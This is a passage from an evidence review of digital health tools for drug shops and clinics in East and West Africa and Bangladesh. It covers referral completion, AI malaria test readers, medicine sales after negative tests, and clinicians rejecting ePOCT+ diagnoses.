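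None of these labels means that the health worker decided against referral. If Afya-Tek copied this design, an ignored prompt would produce no referral, and the completion rate would not change. If a dispenser sees 100 children with danger signs and refers 40, and 36 of those reach the clinic, the programme reports 90% completion, although 64 of the 100 children never got there. A better measure would divide arrivals by the number of patients with danger signs.

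"Expired" is also ambiguous. The family may have stayed at home or gone to a different clinic, or a nurse may have treated the child and forgotten to record it. The developers had not decided whether users needed a way to cancel a referral made by mistake, and left that feature out of the first version.

Afya-Tek could probably find some of the missing cases. Supervisors of community health workers can see which danger signs a screening found, where a referral came from and how accurate it was. If the drug shops' screening answers are stored in the same way, a programme officer could search for children who had a danger sign and should have been referred, but were not. Someone would still have to ask the dispenser why.

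### Supervision by dashboard, WhatsApp and visit

Council health managers monitor Afya-Tek users' activity on a desktop dashboard, and supervisors have a version for their phones. Programme staff answer questions in WhatsApp groups, make follow-up calls, and visit with council health managers to watch users work with clients and help on the spot. D-tree's *Afya-Tek, a people-centered digital referral system* adds that staff assessed health workers with checklists and ran workshops where supervisors and local officials learned to read the dashboards and drew up plans for fixing problems.

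Most of this supervision serves the community health workers. D-tree trained 49 supervisors for 240 community health workers, about one for every five. It also trained 142 dispensers, but its list of trainees includes no supervisors for them. The council's managers and the programme's own staff could monitor the shops, but they were responsible for the whole district.

This kind of supervision is also too slow to help a dispenser who is unsure whether the child at the counter had a convulsion or was only shivering. A dashboard may show after a month that a shop never refers anyone, and a visit may uncover the reason. The dispenser could ask in a WhatsApp group, but Dillip and colleagues do not describe anyone whose job was to answer while the patient waited. The app therefore offers one form of escalation, sending the patient to a clinic. Otherwise, the dispenser handles the case alone.

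### Why a referred patient stays at home

In D-tree's Kibaha survey, 83% of drug-shop clients had chosen the shop because it was near home, while only 12% of clinic clients gave that reason for choosing the clinic. D-tree does not state its sample size, but the gap is wide. Most residents live within two kilometres of a drug shop. Referring a family to a clinic means asking them to take a seriously ill child on the longer journey they had just avoided.

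Cost is harder to predict at a clinic than in a shop. Public facilities in Kibaha provide most medicines free to exempt groups, but some charge anyway, and some medicines are not covered. D-tree found that these charges surprised patients. A family also has to pay for transport before it knows what the clinic will charge. Among clients who had failed to get a medicine, cost was a barrier for 56% at clinics and 70% at drug shops. These percentages are based on few people, since 99% of clients said they had got what they needed, and a survey of clients misses anyone who stayed at home because of the expense.

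The time of day can also affect whether a patient follows up on a referral. *Introducing rapid diagnostic tests for malaria into drug shops in Uganda* describes shops that often stayed open until ten at night and did most of their trade in the evening. If a patient is referred at nine at night, the nearest clinic may be closed, and by morning the fever may have gone down.

When a child improves after a first dose, staying at home can seem sensible to everybody involved. A medicine that lowers the child's temperature removes the symptom that worried the family, but the infection may be getting worse. A dispenser who sells a fever medicine along with the referral may therefore unintentionally make the family less likely to travel to the clinic. Some referral rules rely on waiting to see whether a medicine works. *Community referral in home management of malaria in western Uganda* (Källander,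 Tomson and colleagues, 2006) reports on a scheme in which volunteers gave feverish children malaria medicine and referred those whose fever persisted. The scheme also called for referring children with danger signs, for whom waiting is dangerous.

Trained clinicians also keep patients who should go to hospital. Kaunda-Khangamwa, Steinhardt and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of mobile phone text message reminders on health workers’ adherence*, cite earlier surveys in southern Malawi in which only 6% of patients with suspected severe malaria were correctly treated and referred. They interviewed 50 health workers at 22 public and church-run facilities in the country, and some admitted that they did not follow the referral rule. These health workers said that families asked not to be referred, there was no ambulance or money for transport, or the patient lived too far away. One clinician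 gave injections at the health centre and sent patients to hospital only if they did not respond.

These overrides have good practical reasons, and a clinician who has injectable medicines and can watch the patient may be able to make them work, but a dispenser usually can't. If a family refuses to travel, she can sell them a medicine or turn them away, and an instruction to refer doesn't help her do either. An app could at least record the refusal and alert the community health worker that day, instead of waiting for a confirmation that won't come.

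To find out which of these reasons matter most, researchers have to look for the patients who did not arrive. Källander and colleagues visited the volunteers every two weeks for 20 weeks, collected their forms and then traced the referred children, in an area with 3,600 children under five. *Completion of community health worker initiated patient referrals* (Jarolimova, Baguma and colleagues, 2018) followed up referrals from eight Ugandan villages. Both studies started with everyone who was referred, so they did not rely on clinics to report their own arrivals. But they studied referrals by community volunteers and health workers. The volunteers in western Uganda gave the medicine away free and had no sale to lose, so their completion rates cannot be used as estimates for drug shops.

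Even a rate from Ugandan drug shops would need careful interpretation, because about half of the staff in the shops approached for the malaria-test trial were qualified health workers, at least at the level of an enrolled nurse. A mother may take a nurse's advice to go to a clinic more seriously than a shopkeeper's. *Introducing rapid diagnostic tests for malaria into registered drug shops in Uganda* (Mbonye, Clarke and colleagues, 2015) lists referral, severe illness and relations with the child's carers among the issues that arise when shops begin testing. A seller who has just charged for a test may find it especially awkward to send the family away without a medicine.

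### Dispensers who fear "policing" a clinician

Referring a patient to a clinic rarely offends staff there, but sending one back because the prescription looks wrong may well do so. Dispensers in Kibaha filled prescriptions they doubted, partly because they could not contact the prescriber. The interviews in Malawi suggest that being able to contact the prescriber would solve only part of the problem.

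The 28 dispensers among those interviewed worked in the pharmacies of health centres and hospitals, often near the clinician who had written the prescription. Dispensers in Malawi have little formal training, and in some facilities a labourer or security guard does the job. For six months in 2015, the researchers had sent health workers two text messages a day about treatment guidelines. One message gave the number of malaria tablets for each range of body weight, so a dispenser could check a prescription against it. The messages were fixed reminders, not tailored to individual patients.

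Some dispensers used them to get a dose corrected. One sent a patient back because information was missing from the child's health record, and showed the doctor the message on the phone. The doctor then revised the prescription. Others noticed that a dose was wrong for the child's weight but kept quiet, even though the clinician was in the same building. They were afraid of being labelled as "policing" the person in charge, whom they would have to work with the next day.

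In the successful challenge, the dispenser did not have to claim to know better than the doctor, because the objection was based on a written guideline that both were supposed to follow. Software could help a drug shop dispenser in the same way by showing the official dose next to the prescribed one on a phone. This would help less when the dispenser doubts the diagnosis, since guidelines seldom give a single right answer there, or when the prescriber is several kilometres away and the customer wants the medicine now.

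Some clinicians welcomed the checks, especially on trainees, who sometimes prescribed too much or too little. It helped when the person in charge had read the messages aloud at morning meetings, because everyone then knew the rule before anyone had to invoke it. But the messages made little difference overall. In the trial of 105 facilities, correct malaria treatment improved by about 4 percentage points, which could have been chance. Health workers blamed heavy workloads, missing medicines and a lack of supervision, and half of them wanted more supervisory visits to reinforce the messages.

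The equivalent for a drug shop would be an advance agreement with the local clinic that dispensers may question a prescription and that someone at the clinic will answer the phone. Afya-Tek already connects drug shops to clinics, but the connection, as described, sends dispensers' referrals to the clinic and returns no questions or answers.

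## AI test reading and remote doctors in medicine shops in Nigeria and Bangladesh

Programmes in Nigeria and Bangladesh try to help during the sale, unlike Afya-Tek's dashboards and visits. Nigerian vendors can photograph a malaria test and have software read it, and pharmacies in Bangladesh have tried a digital system that links them with telemedicine doctors. There seem to be no published figures on how often sellers in either country reject advice from AI. The closest measure comes from trials of ordinary malaria tests in medicine shops, in which interviewers asked customers what they had bought after a negative result.

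### How Sproxil reads a test

Sproxil helps customers check whether a medicine is genuine. Packs of artemisinin-based combination therapy (ACT), the standard malaria treatment, carry a 13-digit code that the customer can send by text message. Sproxil has added a test reader to this service. According to Osasome (2026), a PPMV or pharmacist does the rapid malaria test, photographs it and sends the picture by WhatsApp, and the software classifies it as positive, negative or invalid within seconds. The result and its location then feed a map for the National Malaria Elimination Programme.

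Trust Radio's *NMEP, Sproxil Set AI Roadmap for Nigeria’s Private Sector Malaria Response* (2026) adds that the system links each photograph to the code on the pack sold, and that a survey ten days later asks whether the patient has recovered and finished the medicine. This link could reveal overrides without any typing, because if the test is negative and the pack contains an ACT, somebody has gone against the result. But the record would not show whether the vendor misread the strip, distrusted it or gave in to the customer. The published accounts mention no field for the vendor's own reading or reasons. As in Afya-Tek, a vendor can also avoid the record by not using the tool.

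The August 2026 plan builds on an agreement from the previous December. Oboh (2025), in *Sproxil partners Nigeria’s NMEP, PVAC to combat malaria through AI-powered surveillance*, described a "test, treat, and track" model linked to a scheme for government and manufacturers to share the cost of tests and ACTs. The August plan covers all 36 states and the federal capital. It also adds AISHA, a chatbot that trains health workers and answers their questions, and cooperation with the World Health Organization on data standards.

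Sproxil's main evidence is its own count of more than 24,000 tests read at vendors' counters by spring 2026. It also says the system operates at "thousands" of shops. If that means at least 2,000, the average shop had sent in about 12 photographs or fewer. The count does not measure how many readings were correct. Sproxil and the malaria programme plan state pilots to validate the model, and people at the August meeting called for scientific validation, so national expansion was planned before the model had been validated.

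### Invalid tests and unreadable photographs

Every strip has a control line that should appear whether or not the patient has malaria. If the line is missing, the test has failed, perhaps because the user added too little blood, and it usually has to be repeated with a new strip. If the strip is fine but the picture is blurred, the vendor only needs to take another picture. Sproxil's three categories do not clearly separate failed tests from blurred pictures, and neither Osasome nor Trust Radio explains what a vendor should do after an "invalid" reading.

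HealthPulse, a similar reader made by the Seattle non-profit Audere, has a separate check for blur and other faults, and asks the user to retake a poor photograph. But its AI handled failed tests and poor photographs badly in *Evaluating the performance of an artificial intelligence-based electronic reader* (2025), which compared it with a trained panel on 106,877 photographs from health facilities in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Uganda. The AI recognised 84.8% of the tests that the panel called invalid, but the panel agreed with only 42.8% of the AI's "invalid" labels. A vendor who opened a new strip after each "invalid" label would waste more than half of them. The AI labelled only 0.8% of the photographs the panel could not interpret as uninterpretable. It put the rest in other categories, so the user would have no warning from those results that the picture was unreadable.

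*Use of a health worker-targeted smartphone app* (Skjefte, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of HealthPulse in Busia, western Kenya, in which 72 of 223 health workers remembered being prompted to retake a picture. When asked why they had sometimes kept the picture they had, 61% of the 72 said it was good enough and a third said retaking it had not worked.

### Accuracy in a clinic and in a shop

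HealthPulse did well on ordinary results. It agreed with the panel on 96.8% of all photographs. For both positive and negative tests, its recall (the share of tests with that result that it found) and precision (the share of its readings of that result that were right) were above 97%. But trained study staff took the photographs, and about half of the tests were positive. *Characteristics of healthcare workers and health facilities*, an analysis of testing in the same countries, gives positivity rates from 45.3% in Nigeria to 59.7% in Côte d'Ivoire.

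In the Lagos vendor shops of a trial described below, only 13% of tests were positive. If an AI reader got 97% of both positive and negative strips right, then out of 1,000 tests there it would correctly report 126 of the 130 positives and wrongly report 26 of the 870 negatives as positive. About one in six of its positive readings would be wrong, compared with about one in 33 where half the tests are positive. A vendor who looks at the strip again before selling an ACT could catch some of these errors.

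Faint test lines are harder for both software and people to read. In the four-country study, a faint line cut the odds of a correct positive reading to about a fiftieth. If the AI caught 99% of positives with a clear line, it would catch about two-thirds of those with a faint one. *Malaria RDT (mRDT) interpretation accuracy by frontline health workers compared to AI* (Frade, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a smaller study in Kano, northern Nigeria, had more encouraging results. F1000's *VeriXiv research spotlight*, an interview with Frade, reports that AI correctly read 90.2% of 163 faint positives, and frontline health workers 76.1%. Across all the tests, the AI had an accuracy score of 96.4 out of 100 and the health workers 95.3.

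An AI reader is therefore most useful to a vendor when a line is hard to see, which is also when she is most likely to reject a correct reading. Before the Busia trial, only half of the health workers recognised a light line in a sample picture as positive, and 12.6% recognised a very faint one. A vendor with similar eyesight and training who saw one line on the strip when the phone showed "positive" would think she had good reason to trust her own reading.

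Elmi's October 2026 review, *From test result to surveillance record*, calls AI readers promising but finds too little evidence to treat them as proven.

### When the reader and the user disagree

The large accuracy studies do not show what users do when the AI contradicts them, because the users never saw its reading. *Assessing the accuracy of the recording and reporting* confirms that researchers in the four-country study withheld the AI's reading from health workers and everyone else involved. In Busia, the app guided users through reading the strip themselves and did not interpret it.

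Chemists and other private providers in Kisumu, Kenya, do see the AI's reading, followed by a recommendation to treat or refer. PharmAccess' *How AI and data can change the fight against Malaria in Kenya* (2025) reports more than 26,000 tests by 96 users in ten months, and says that the AI caught incorrect human readings 1% of the time. PharmAccess runs the project with Audere and the county, so this is not independent evidence either. The 1% is also surprisingly low, because if the AI misread 3% of photographs, as in the four-country study, its readings should differ from users' at least that often unless users made the same mistakes. The photographs may have been better in Kisumu, or PharmAccess may have counted only the disagreements in which a reviewer agreed with the AI. Users may also have entered their reading after seeing the AI's, which would hide disagreement. PharmAccess does not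 report whether anyone changed a reading or a sale after seeing the AI's reading.

Health workers do not always record the result they saw. In the four-country data, workers wrongly recorded 5.1% to 7.3% of results as positive, and 0.7% to 3.7% as negative. Carelessness alone would be unlikely to produce so many more errors in one direction. In Benin, workers who believed in treating patients after a negative test were more likely to record a negative or invalid result as positive. Some of them may have been recording results to match a treatment they had already chosen, which is harder to do when there is a photograph of the test.

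In Busia, the app asked for a reason whenever a user gave malaria medicine after a negative test. Its users were 200 community health volunteers and 23 private clinic workers, including nurses, clinical officers and laboratory technicians. After removing duplicates, Skjefte and colleagues counted 154 such cases in 4,399 tests. One clinic worker accounted for 105 of them, and the volunteers for only one. That clinic worker explained that a microscope had shown malaria, but the researchers could not tell whether microscopy results had been available. Other users wrote that the symptoms were clear, that the patient had demanded the medicine or that they felt obliged to give it. A microscope result would be a sound reason for an override, but a programme has to check that the result exists.

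Counting photographs can overstate the number of tests done. In the same trial, Skjefte and colleagues found that 879 of the 5,278 tests, or 17%, were repeat pictures of a strip that the same worker had already photographed for another patient. The rate works out at 22% in private clinics and 10% among volunteers. Kisumu gives each test a unique code to prevent such repeats. Sproxil's count of 24,000 may include some.

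Better evidence from Nigerian vendors may come from Ogun State, where pharmacies, vendors and public clinics began using an Audere app in February 2026. PharmAccess's *Connected Diagnostics* (2026) reports the launch and the first recorded tests, but no outcomes.

### Malaria medicine after a negative test

Researchers in two linked trials, both called TESTsmART, put ordinary malaria tests into medicine shops and then interviewed customers as they left. *A cluster-randomized trial of client and provider directed financial interventions* (Visser, Laktabai and colleagues) covers 48 PPMV shops in Lagos from March 2022 to February 2023. *A cluster-randomized trial of client and provider-directed financial interventions* (Laktabai, Kimachas and colleagues, 2023) covers 39 retail medicine outlets in western Kenya, which received a small stipend towards hiring a laboratory technician. The sellers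 uploaded a photograph of each test through an app but read the strips themselves.

| | Lagos | Western Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected malaria cases tested in the shop | 23% | 49% |
| Tests that were positive | 13% | 35% |
| Bought an ACT after a positive test | 82% (46 of 56) | 73% (612 of 842) |
| Bought an ACT after a negative test | 26.4% (99 of 375) | 25.3% (393 of 1,554) |
| Bought an ACT without a test | 57.7% (960 of 1,663) | 75% (1,666 of 2,220) |
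| ACTs that went to people with a positive test | 8% | 27% |

In both places, about one customer in four bought an ACT after a negative test, despite large differences in how common malaria was. Including other malaria medicines raises the share in Lagos to 36% (136 of 375). Some of these customers may have had malaria, since heat-damaged kits, too little blood and certain parasite mutations can make a test miss an infection. But most of the sales were probably unnecessary, because if all 99 ACT buyers in Lagos had been infected, the tests would have missed 99 infections and found only 56.

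The trials did not randomise who took a test, so the large gap between tested and untested customers may overstate the benefit of testing. A customer who pays for a test may already be readier to accept the result than one who asks for an ACT by name. Goodman, Tougher and colleagues (2023), in *Improving malaria case management with artemisinin-based combination therapies*, reviewed other African trials of testing in medicine shops and found that sellers generally followed the test result in over three-quarters of cases, though much less often in some studies. None of the eligible studies examined testing on a large scale.

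Individual shops also differed widely from the average. Five of the 48 Lagos shops did 41% of the tests, and some did none. In Kenya, the share of tested customers whose treatment matched the result ranged from 40% to 97% between outlets. Programme staff who review overrides would learn more from visiting the shops at the bottom of that range than from retraining everyone.

The shops' own records would probably have given a more favourable picture. Goodman and colleagues rank sellers' records among the sources most open to bias, because sellers may write down what they think is correct. They consider interviews with departing customers less vulnerable. An AI reader's log is open to the same bias as sellers' records.

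### A subsidy that stopped at the counter

The trials also tested whether financial incentives could bring sales into line with test results. In the intervention shops, customers who tested positive were entitled to a free ACT, and the researchers repaid the shop. All the intervention shops in Lagos, and one of the two intervention groups in Kenya, also received a small payment for each test. (The Lagos paper gives this payment as 250 naira in one place and 100 in another.) Customers who tested negative had to pay full price if they still wanted an ACT, which they did not need. This arrangement should have made testing more attractive and buying an ACT after a negative result less attractive.

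The offer made no measurable difference. In Lagos, 7.8% of ACTs sold in the intervention shops went to people with a positive test, compared with 8.8% in the other shops, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a halving or a doubling. In Kenya, neither intervention group differed clearly from the control group in testing, following the result or selling ACTs without a test.

Most customers did not get the free medicine. In Lagos, none of the 28 people who tested positive and remembered what they had paid for their ACT had received it free. In Kenya, about one in five customers entitled to a free ACT reported getting one, while many others did not know what they had been charged. Laktabai and colleagues suggest that some owners kept the money, perhaps because they were struggling to stay in business. They also mention that repayment came days after the sale. Visser and colleagues add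 that shop attendants may not have understood the offer.

The trials therefore show that paying shops to pass on a discount can fail, but they do not show that customers ignore prices. An earlier trial in western Kenya gave the discount directly to patients. Community health workers offered free tests in the villages and gave people who tested positive a voucher to use at a shop, so the shop controlled neither the test result nor the discount. *Improving rational use of ACTs through diagnosis-dependent subsidies* (Laktabai and colleagues) reports that this reduced unnecessary use of ACTs. Telling customers about the offer also helped. When community health workers handed out leaflets at the Kenyan shops, testing in the two intervention groups rose from 33% to 51% and from 36% to 63%, which suggests that sellers had not been mentioning the test to everyone.

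Lost sales may be less of an obstacle than sellers fear. In Lagos, customers with a negative test spent a median of 950 naira, compared with 850 for untested customers. After the usual 250 naira for the test, that leaves about 700 naira for medicines, 150 less than untested customers spent. But the shop made 130 naira on the test, which it bought for 120. On these figures, both groups were worth about the same to the shop, although people who pay for tests may have more to spend.

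### How rejecting a strip differs from rejecting an AI

Selling an ACT after a negative malaria test is the closest measured equivalent to a dispenser overriding AI advice. The sale takes place in a medicine shop, the seller has the test result, the guideline for that result is clear, and an interviewer can establish whether the sale went against it.

But the seller has usually not disputed how the strip was read. She can see that it has one line, and she may agree that it is negative but doubt the test or prefer not to argue. An AI reader adds another possible error, since it can misread a strip that worked perfectly. A seller who overrides the reader may therefore mean that the strip has two lines, which a supervisor can check against the photograph, or that the child has malaria whatever the strip shows, which a photograph cannot settle. A log needs to record these two kinds of override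 separately.

The interviews also recorded what customers bought but not whether the customer or the vendor made the decision. In group discussions after the Lagos trial, shop staff said that customers often arrived convinced they had malaria and needed to be persuaded of a negative result. A second reading by phone might persuade some of them, but a false positive from the phone might also lead a vendor to sell an ACT after a test she would have read correctly alone. Neither effect can be predicted from the TESTsmART figures, and the share of customers who bought an ACT after a negative test (26%) is not an estimate of how often vendors would override Sproxil's reader.

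### Prescriptions and remote doctors in Bangladesh

A malaria test cannot show whether a patient needs an antibiotic. In Lagos, 18% of customers who tested negative for malaria left with an antibiotic. The Bangladeshi project addresses the decision about whether a patient needs an antibiotic and involves a doctor in it.

Ghosh, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating AI-Driven Triage into Digital Pharmacy Systems for Rational Antibiotic Use*, describe a digital system that connects pharmacies, telemedicine doctors and policymakers. After 28 community pharmacies began using it, the share of people who self-medicated with antibiotics fell from 4.05% to 0.86%, and the share who bought antibiotics with a prescription rose from 27.6% to 43.5%.

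None of this is evidence for AI, because the pharmacy results come from the digital system without an AI symptom checker. Ghosh and colleagues propose adding one that combines a model to sort structured answers with a language model to interpret a patient's own description. They expect it to help pharmacists give advice and doctors refer patients promptly.

The figures also do not prove that the digital system caused the change. They compare one period with another, so new enforcement, a public campaign or a different season could explain part of it. The rise in prescribed purchases was 15.9 percentage points, five times the fall in self-medication, but it is unclear whether the two percentages cover the same group of customers. If they do, the total share who obtained antibiotics rose from about 32% to 44%; if they do not, the percentages cannot be added.

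A telemedicine link can raise the share of antibiotic sales with a prescription in two ways. The doctor may refuse antibiotics to people who don't need them, or may write prescriptions for sales that would have happened anyway. To tell these apart, someone would have to review a sample of consultations and record how often the doctor advised against an antibiotic and whether the customer then left without one.

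### Repeating the test or calling a doctor

A repeat test is useful for only a narrow range of doubts, such as when a missing control line gives the vendor an objective reason to test again. She can do it alone, without a network connection or anyone's permission. In Lagos a second strip would cost the shop 120 naira or the customer 250, and the test used in Busia takes at least 15 minutes to develop. A customer who has to pay again because a test failed may well ask for the medicine instead, so a programme should replace invalid strips free of charge. This would cost little if strips fail as rarely as in Busia, where seven of the 4,399 tests had no control line.

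Repeating a test does little to catch errors that both strips share. A second strip from a box left in the sun may fail in the same way, and a second test of the same type will also miss a parasite that the first cannot detect. Most importantly, a correct negative result does not explain the patient's fever, and 87% of tests in Lagos were negative.

A remote doctor can ask about a cough or a rash and decide whether the patient needs an antibiotic, another test or a hospital. Customers may also accept a refusal more readily from a doctor than from a seller. But the doctor depends on what the seller reports and on a working connection. Demand could be high. If a tenth of Sproxil's 24,000 tests had led to a ten-minute call, doctors would have spent 400 hours on the phone.

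The two remedies work best at different points in the same visit. A vendor could retake a bad photograph, repeat a test if the strip shows no control line, and call a clinician only if she or the customer doubts a valid negative result. A child with convulsions should go to hospital without waiting for a retest or a call. The Kisumu programme comes closest to this arrangement because it links chemists with trained private providers and its app can recommend referral, though PharmAccess has not published how many patients completed a referral. Sproxil plans to give vendors a chatbot for continuous assistance, but the published accounts don't mention a doctor or nurse they could call about a patient.

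## Accepting and rejecting diagnoses with ePOCT+ in Tanzania and Rwanda

Override figures are available for public clinics that use ePOCT+, a tablet tool for treating sick children, but not for the drug-shop programmes, because ePOCT+ users accept or reject each diagnosis on the screen. These users have more training than dispensers. In Tanzania they are mostly clinical officers, who have two or three years of clinical training, and nurses. In Rwanda they are nurses. They also don't run a shop, so they don't lose a sale when they refer a child.

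### A consultation with ePOCT+

ePOCT+ follows yes-or-no decision trees, so it is a rule-based tool rather than machine learning. Tan, Cobuccio and colleagues built these trees from the World Health Organization's guidelines for childhood illness, national guidelines and published research, as they explain in *ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite*. Health ministries approve each country's version, according to *The Tools for Integrated Management of Childhood Illness (TIMCI) study protocol*.

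The ePOCT+ override data are still relevant to AI tools, because a nurse who sees "severe pneumonia" on a screen has the same queue outside and the same distance to the hospital whether a fixed rule or a trained model produced the diagnosis. The data are less useful for predicting how she would treat advice she can't trace, since the ePOCT+ developers tried to show the reasoning behind each diagnosis as a simple tree.

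Suppose a mother brings in a two-year-old with fever and a cough. The nurse enters these complaints, takes the child's measurements and answers the app's questions about symptoms and signs. Depending on her answers, the app may recommend a malaria test, a haemoglobin test for anaemia, a blood oxygen reading from a clip called a pulse oximeter, or a test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation that helps the nurse decide whether to give antibiotics. Few children in such clinics need antibiotics, so the algorithm requires stronger evidence before recommending one.

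The app then lists its diagnoses, usually two or three. The nurse accepts or rejects each one and can add her own. She can also accept or reject the proposed treatments. The app also advises whether to refer the child. The published descriptions mention no field for explaining a rejection, and the researchers learned the reasons through interviews.

The developers worried that clinicians who followed the tablet blindly would neglect what they could see for themselves. Tan (2023) adds in *Optimizing Clinical Algorithms using Healthcare Worker "Feedback Data"* that letting clinicians accept or reject diagnoses respects their judgement and should make them more willing to use the tool.

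*ePOCT+ and the medAL-suite* reports that in early tests with more than 200 patients, clinicians entered signs that led to a severe diagnosis and a referral they disagreed with, so the app now highlights those signs. This should prevent careless entries, but it also shows a clinician who doesn't want to refer which sign to leave out. If she leaves it out, the app never proposes the severe diagnosis, and no rejection is recorded.

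The other change lets users estimate some signs they have not measured, so that they don't get stuck or make up a number. In Tan's figures, Tanzanian users marked the oxygen reading as "not feasible" 19% of the time (range 0 to 93%, presumably across clinics). In a clinic near the top of that range, the app would rarely have an oxygen level to base a severe diagnosis on.

### Which diagnoses clinicians rejected

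A 2025 preprint, *Clinical acceptance of a digital health clinical decision support algorithm for children*, covers 27,593 consultations at 36 clinics between December 2021 and October 2022. For children aged 2 months to 14 years, users accepted 94.1% of the proposed diagnoses in Tanzania and 67.2% in Rwanda. For infants under 2 months, they accepted 61.5% in Tanzania and 45.3% in Rwanda. The preprint's supplement shows that these totals combine very different kinds of entry.

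| Proposed diagnosis | Rejected in Tanzania | Rejected in Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and screening | 5.6% (827 of 14,716) | 45.9% (5,146 of 11,201) |
| Common cold | 1.2% (82 of 6,943) | 8.8% (438 of 5,000) |
| Moderate malnutrition | 27.1% (287 of 1,060) | 65.5% (767 of 1,171) |
| Suspicion of tuberculosis | 69.1% (47 of 68) | 89.8% (1,348 of 1,501) |
| HIV infection unlikely (under 2 months) | 49.6% (319 of 643) | 80.1% (496 of 619) |
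| Severe infection or illness (under 2 months) | 33% (96 of 291) | 61.3% (92 of 150) |

The app proposed "prevention and screening", which is not an illness, for nearly every child over two months. This entry probably accounts for about half of the Rwandan rejections in that age group. If the app made 2.7 proposals per consultation, as it did in a later period, excluding it would raise Rwandan acceptance to about 75%. Tanzanian acceptance would hardly change, so a large gap between the countries would remain.

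"HIV infection unlikely" inflates the count for young infants in a similar way. A nurse who rejected it may have thought that the absence of a disease was not a diagnosis, and probably did not suspect HIV. By contrast, each of the 188 rejections of severe infection or illness in a young infant might have kept a very sick baby from getting hospital care.

Users rarely added diagnoses of their own. In children over two months, they most often added bacterial pneumonia, 52 times in Tanzania and 175 times in Rwanda. In Rwanda, users had added the diagnosis for 31% of all children who had it. Bacterial pneumonia is a reason to prescribe an antibiotic, so users may have added it to justify prescribing one.

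### Judgement and misunderstood labels

The preprint gives three main reasons for rejections: conflict with the clinician's own judgement, misunderstanding of the terms, criteria or recommended care, and reluctance to refer. These reasons come from interviews with 13 people (ten clinical officers, two nurses and one pharmacist). All of them worked in Tanzania, so the interviews include no explanations from staff in Rwanda, where rejection was far more common. The interviewers also asked people why colleagues might reject diagnoses that they themselves had never rejected, so some of the answers are guesses.

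Malnutrition is the main example of a conflict with clinical judgement. One health worker quoted by Tan would "mostly rely on the clinical appearance of the child". Another blamed faulty measurements of height, weight and arm circumference. A clinician is right to reject the diagnosis if the measurement is wrong, but one who rejects a correct measurement because the child looks well ignores the information it was meant to provide. Clinicians judging by eye probably miss many malnourished children. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* (Kulinkina, Rwandarwacu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rwandan nurses identified malnutrition in under 0.5% of consultations without ePOCT+ and in about 5% with it.

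The researchers counted "Suspected malaria" among the badly labelled diagnoses. Tanzanian users rejected it 134 times out of 140, and the developers later renamed it "Malaria test not available". But one health worker explained a rejection by saying that malaria is uncommon in Mbeya, in south-western Tanzania, and that the patient had not travelled. This seems more like sound local knowledge than a misunderstanding. In *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023) report a malaria prevalence of 3.4% among feverish young children in that region. A better label may stop users from rejecting the entry, but it won't change their view that a child there probably doesn't have malaria.

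### Rejecting a diagnosis to avoid a referral

The third reason matters most for patient safety, because rejecting a diagnosis can also remove the advice to refer. If a clinician accepts "severe pneumonia", the app advises her to send the child to hospital. She may think that the child is very ill but that the family won't go, or that she can manage the case herself. If she rejects the diagnosis to clear the referral advice, the record shows a disagreement about the illness, although the real obstacle may have been the bus fare. A supervisor who searches for severe cases without a referral won't find this child.

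In Tan's figures, users rejected a diagnosis of severe pneumonia in 21% of cases in Tanzania (15 of 71) and 40% in Rwanda (64 of 159). For severe dehydration, the rates were 48% and 59%. Reluctance to refer may not explain all of these rejections, because the algorithm may also diagnose severe illness too often. Rwandan nurses gave a severe diagnosis in under 1% of consultations without ePOCT+ and in 12% to 13% with it. Its developers acknowledge that signs sensitive enough to catch most severe illness can also lead to too many hospital referrals.

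Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 children are severely ill, and that the app flags 18 of them along with a tenth of the other 980. It would then flag 116 children, of whom only about one in six would be severely ill. A clinician who rejected alarms at random would usually be right, but would eventually send home a severely ill child whom the app had flagged.

Tan reports that 86% of the children for whom clinicians rejected a severe pneumonia diagnosis were cured by the seventh day. This somewhat supports the clinicians' decisions, but Tan gives no cure rate for the children whose diagnosis they accepted. In 35 of the 79 rejected cases, the app had proposed severe pneumonia because the child's blood oxygen was below 90%. Some of those readings may have been wrong, since movement can distort oximeter readings. But clinicians can easily miss low oxygen by eye, so a child's healthy appearance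 is a weak reason to dismiss a low reading, and repeating the measurement is safer.

Few children were admitted to hospital even when clinicians agreed that they were severely ill. In the Tanzanian trial by Tan, Kavishe and colleagues, clinicians using ePOCT+ recorded 582 severe diagnoses but only 194 referrals. Of the 149 referred children whose later care the researchers could establish, 25 had been admitted by the seventh day. In Rwanda, Kulinkina and colleagues found that 45 of 461 referred children had been admitted. Some of the others may have reached a hospital, been examined and been sent home. Still, a nurse who sees many families not go to hospital may conclude that referring them is pointless.

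The temptation is probably greater in a drug shop, where a referral can also lose the shop a sale. Software could reduce it by letting users record separately whether they agree with the diagnosis and whether the family can travel. A dispenser could then record a severe illness even when they expect the referral to fail.

### Revising the algorithm

The developers used the rejections, the interviews and expert advice to revise ePOCT+. They removed "HIV infection unlikely" from the Tanzanian version and reworded a confusing vaccination question in both countries' versions. Clinicians had often rejected "corneal abrasion" and chosen "severe eye disease" instead, so the developers merged the two, which they could do only because the app had recorded what clinicians chose in place of the rejected diagnosis.

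The supplement gives acceptance rates for a second period, from October 2023 to autumn 2024.

| Group | First period | After the revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Tanzania, 2 months to 14 years | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| Rwanda, 2 months to 14 years | 67.2% | 72.9% |
| Tanzania, under 2 months | 61.5% | 84.1% |
| Rwanda, under 2 months | 45.3% | 42.0% |

Acceptance rose in two groups and fell in two, which fits the preprint's modest claim of improvement for some diagnoses. The big change was the rise among young infants in Tanzania, and removing "HIV infection unlikely" can explain only part of it. Judging by the supplement's list of the most rejected diagnoses, acceptance in the first period would have been about 66% without that entry. The reworded vaccination question may have helped, but Rwanda got the same change and acceptance for young infants fell there. The trial had also ended by the second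 period, and staff may have changed or become used to the tool. No group of clinics kept the old version over the same months, so it is impossible to tell how much of the rise came from the revisions.

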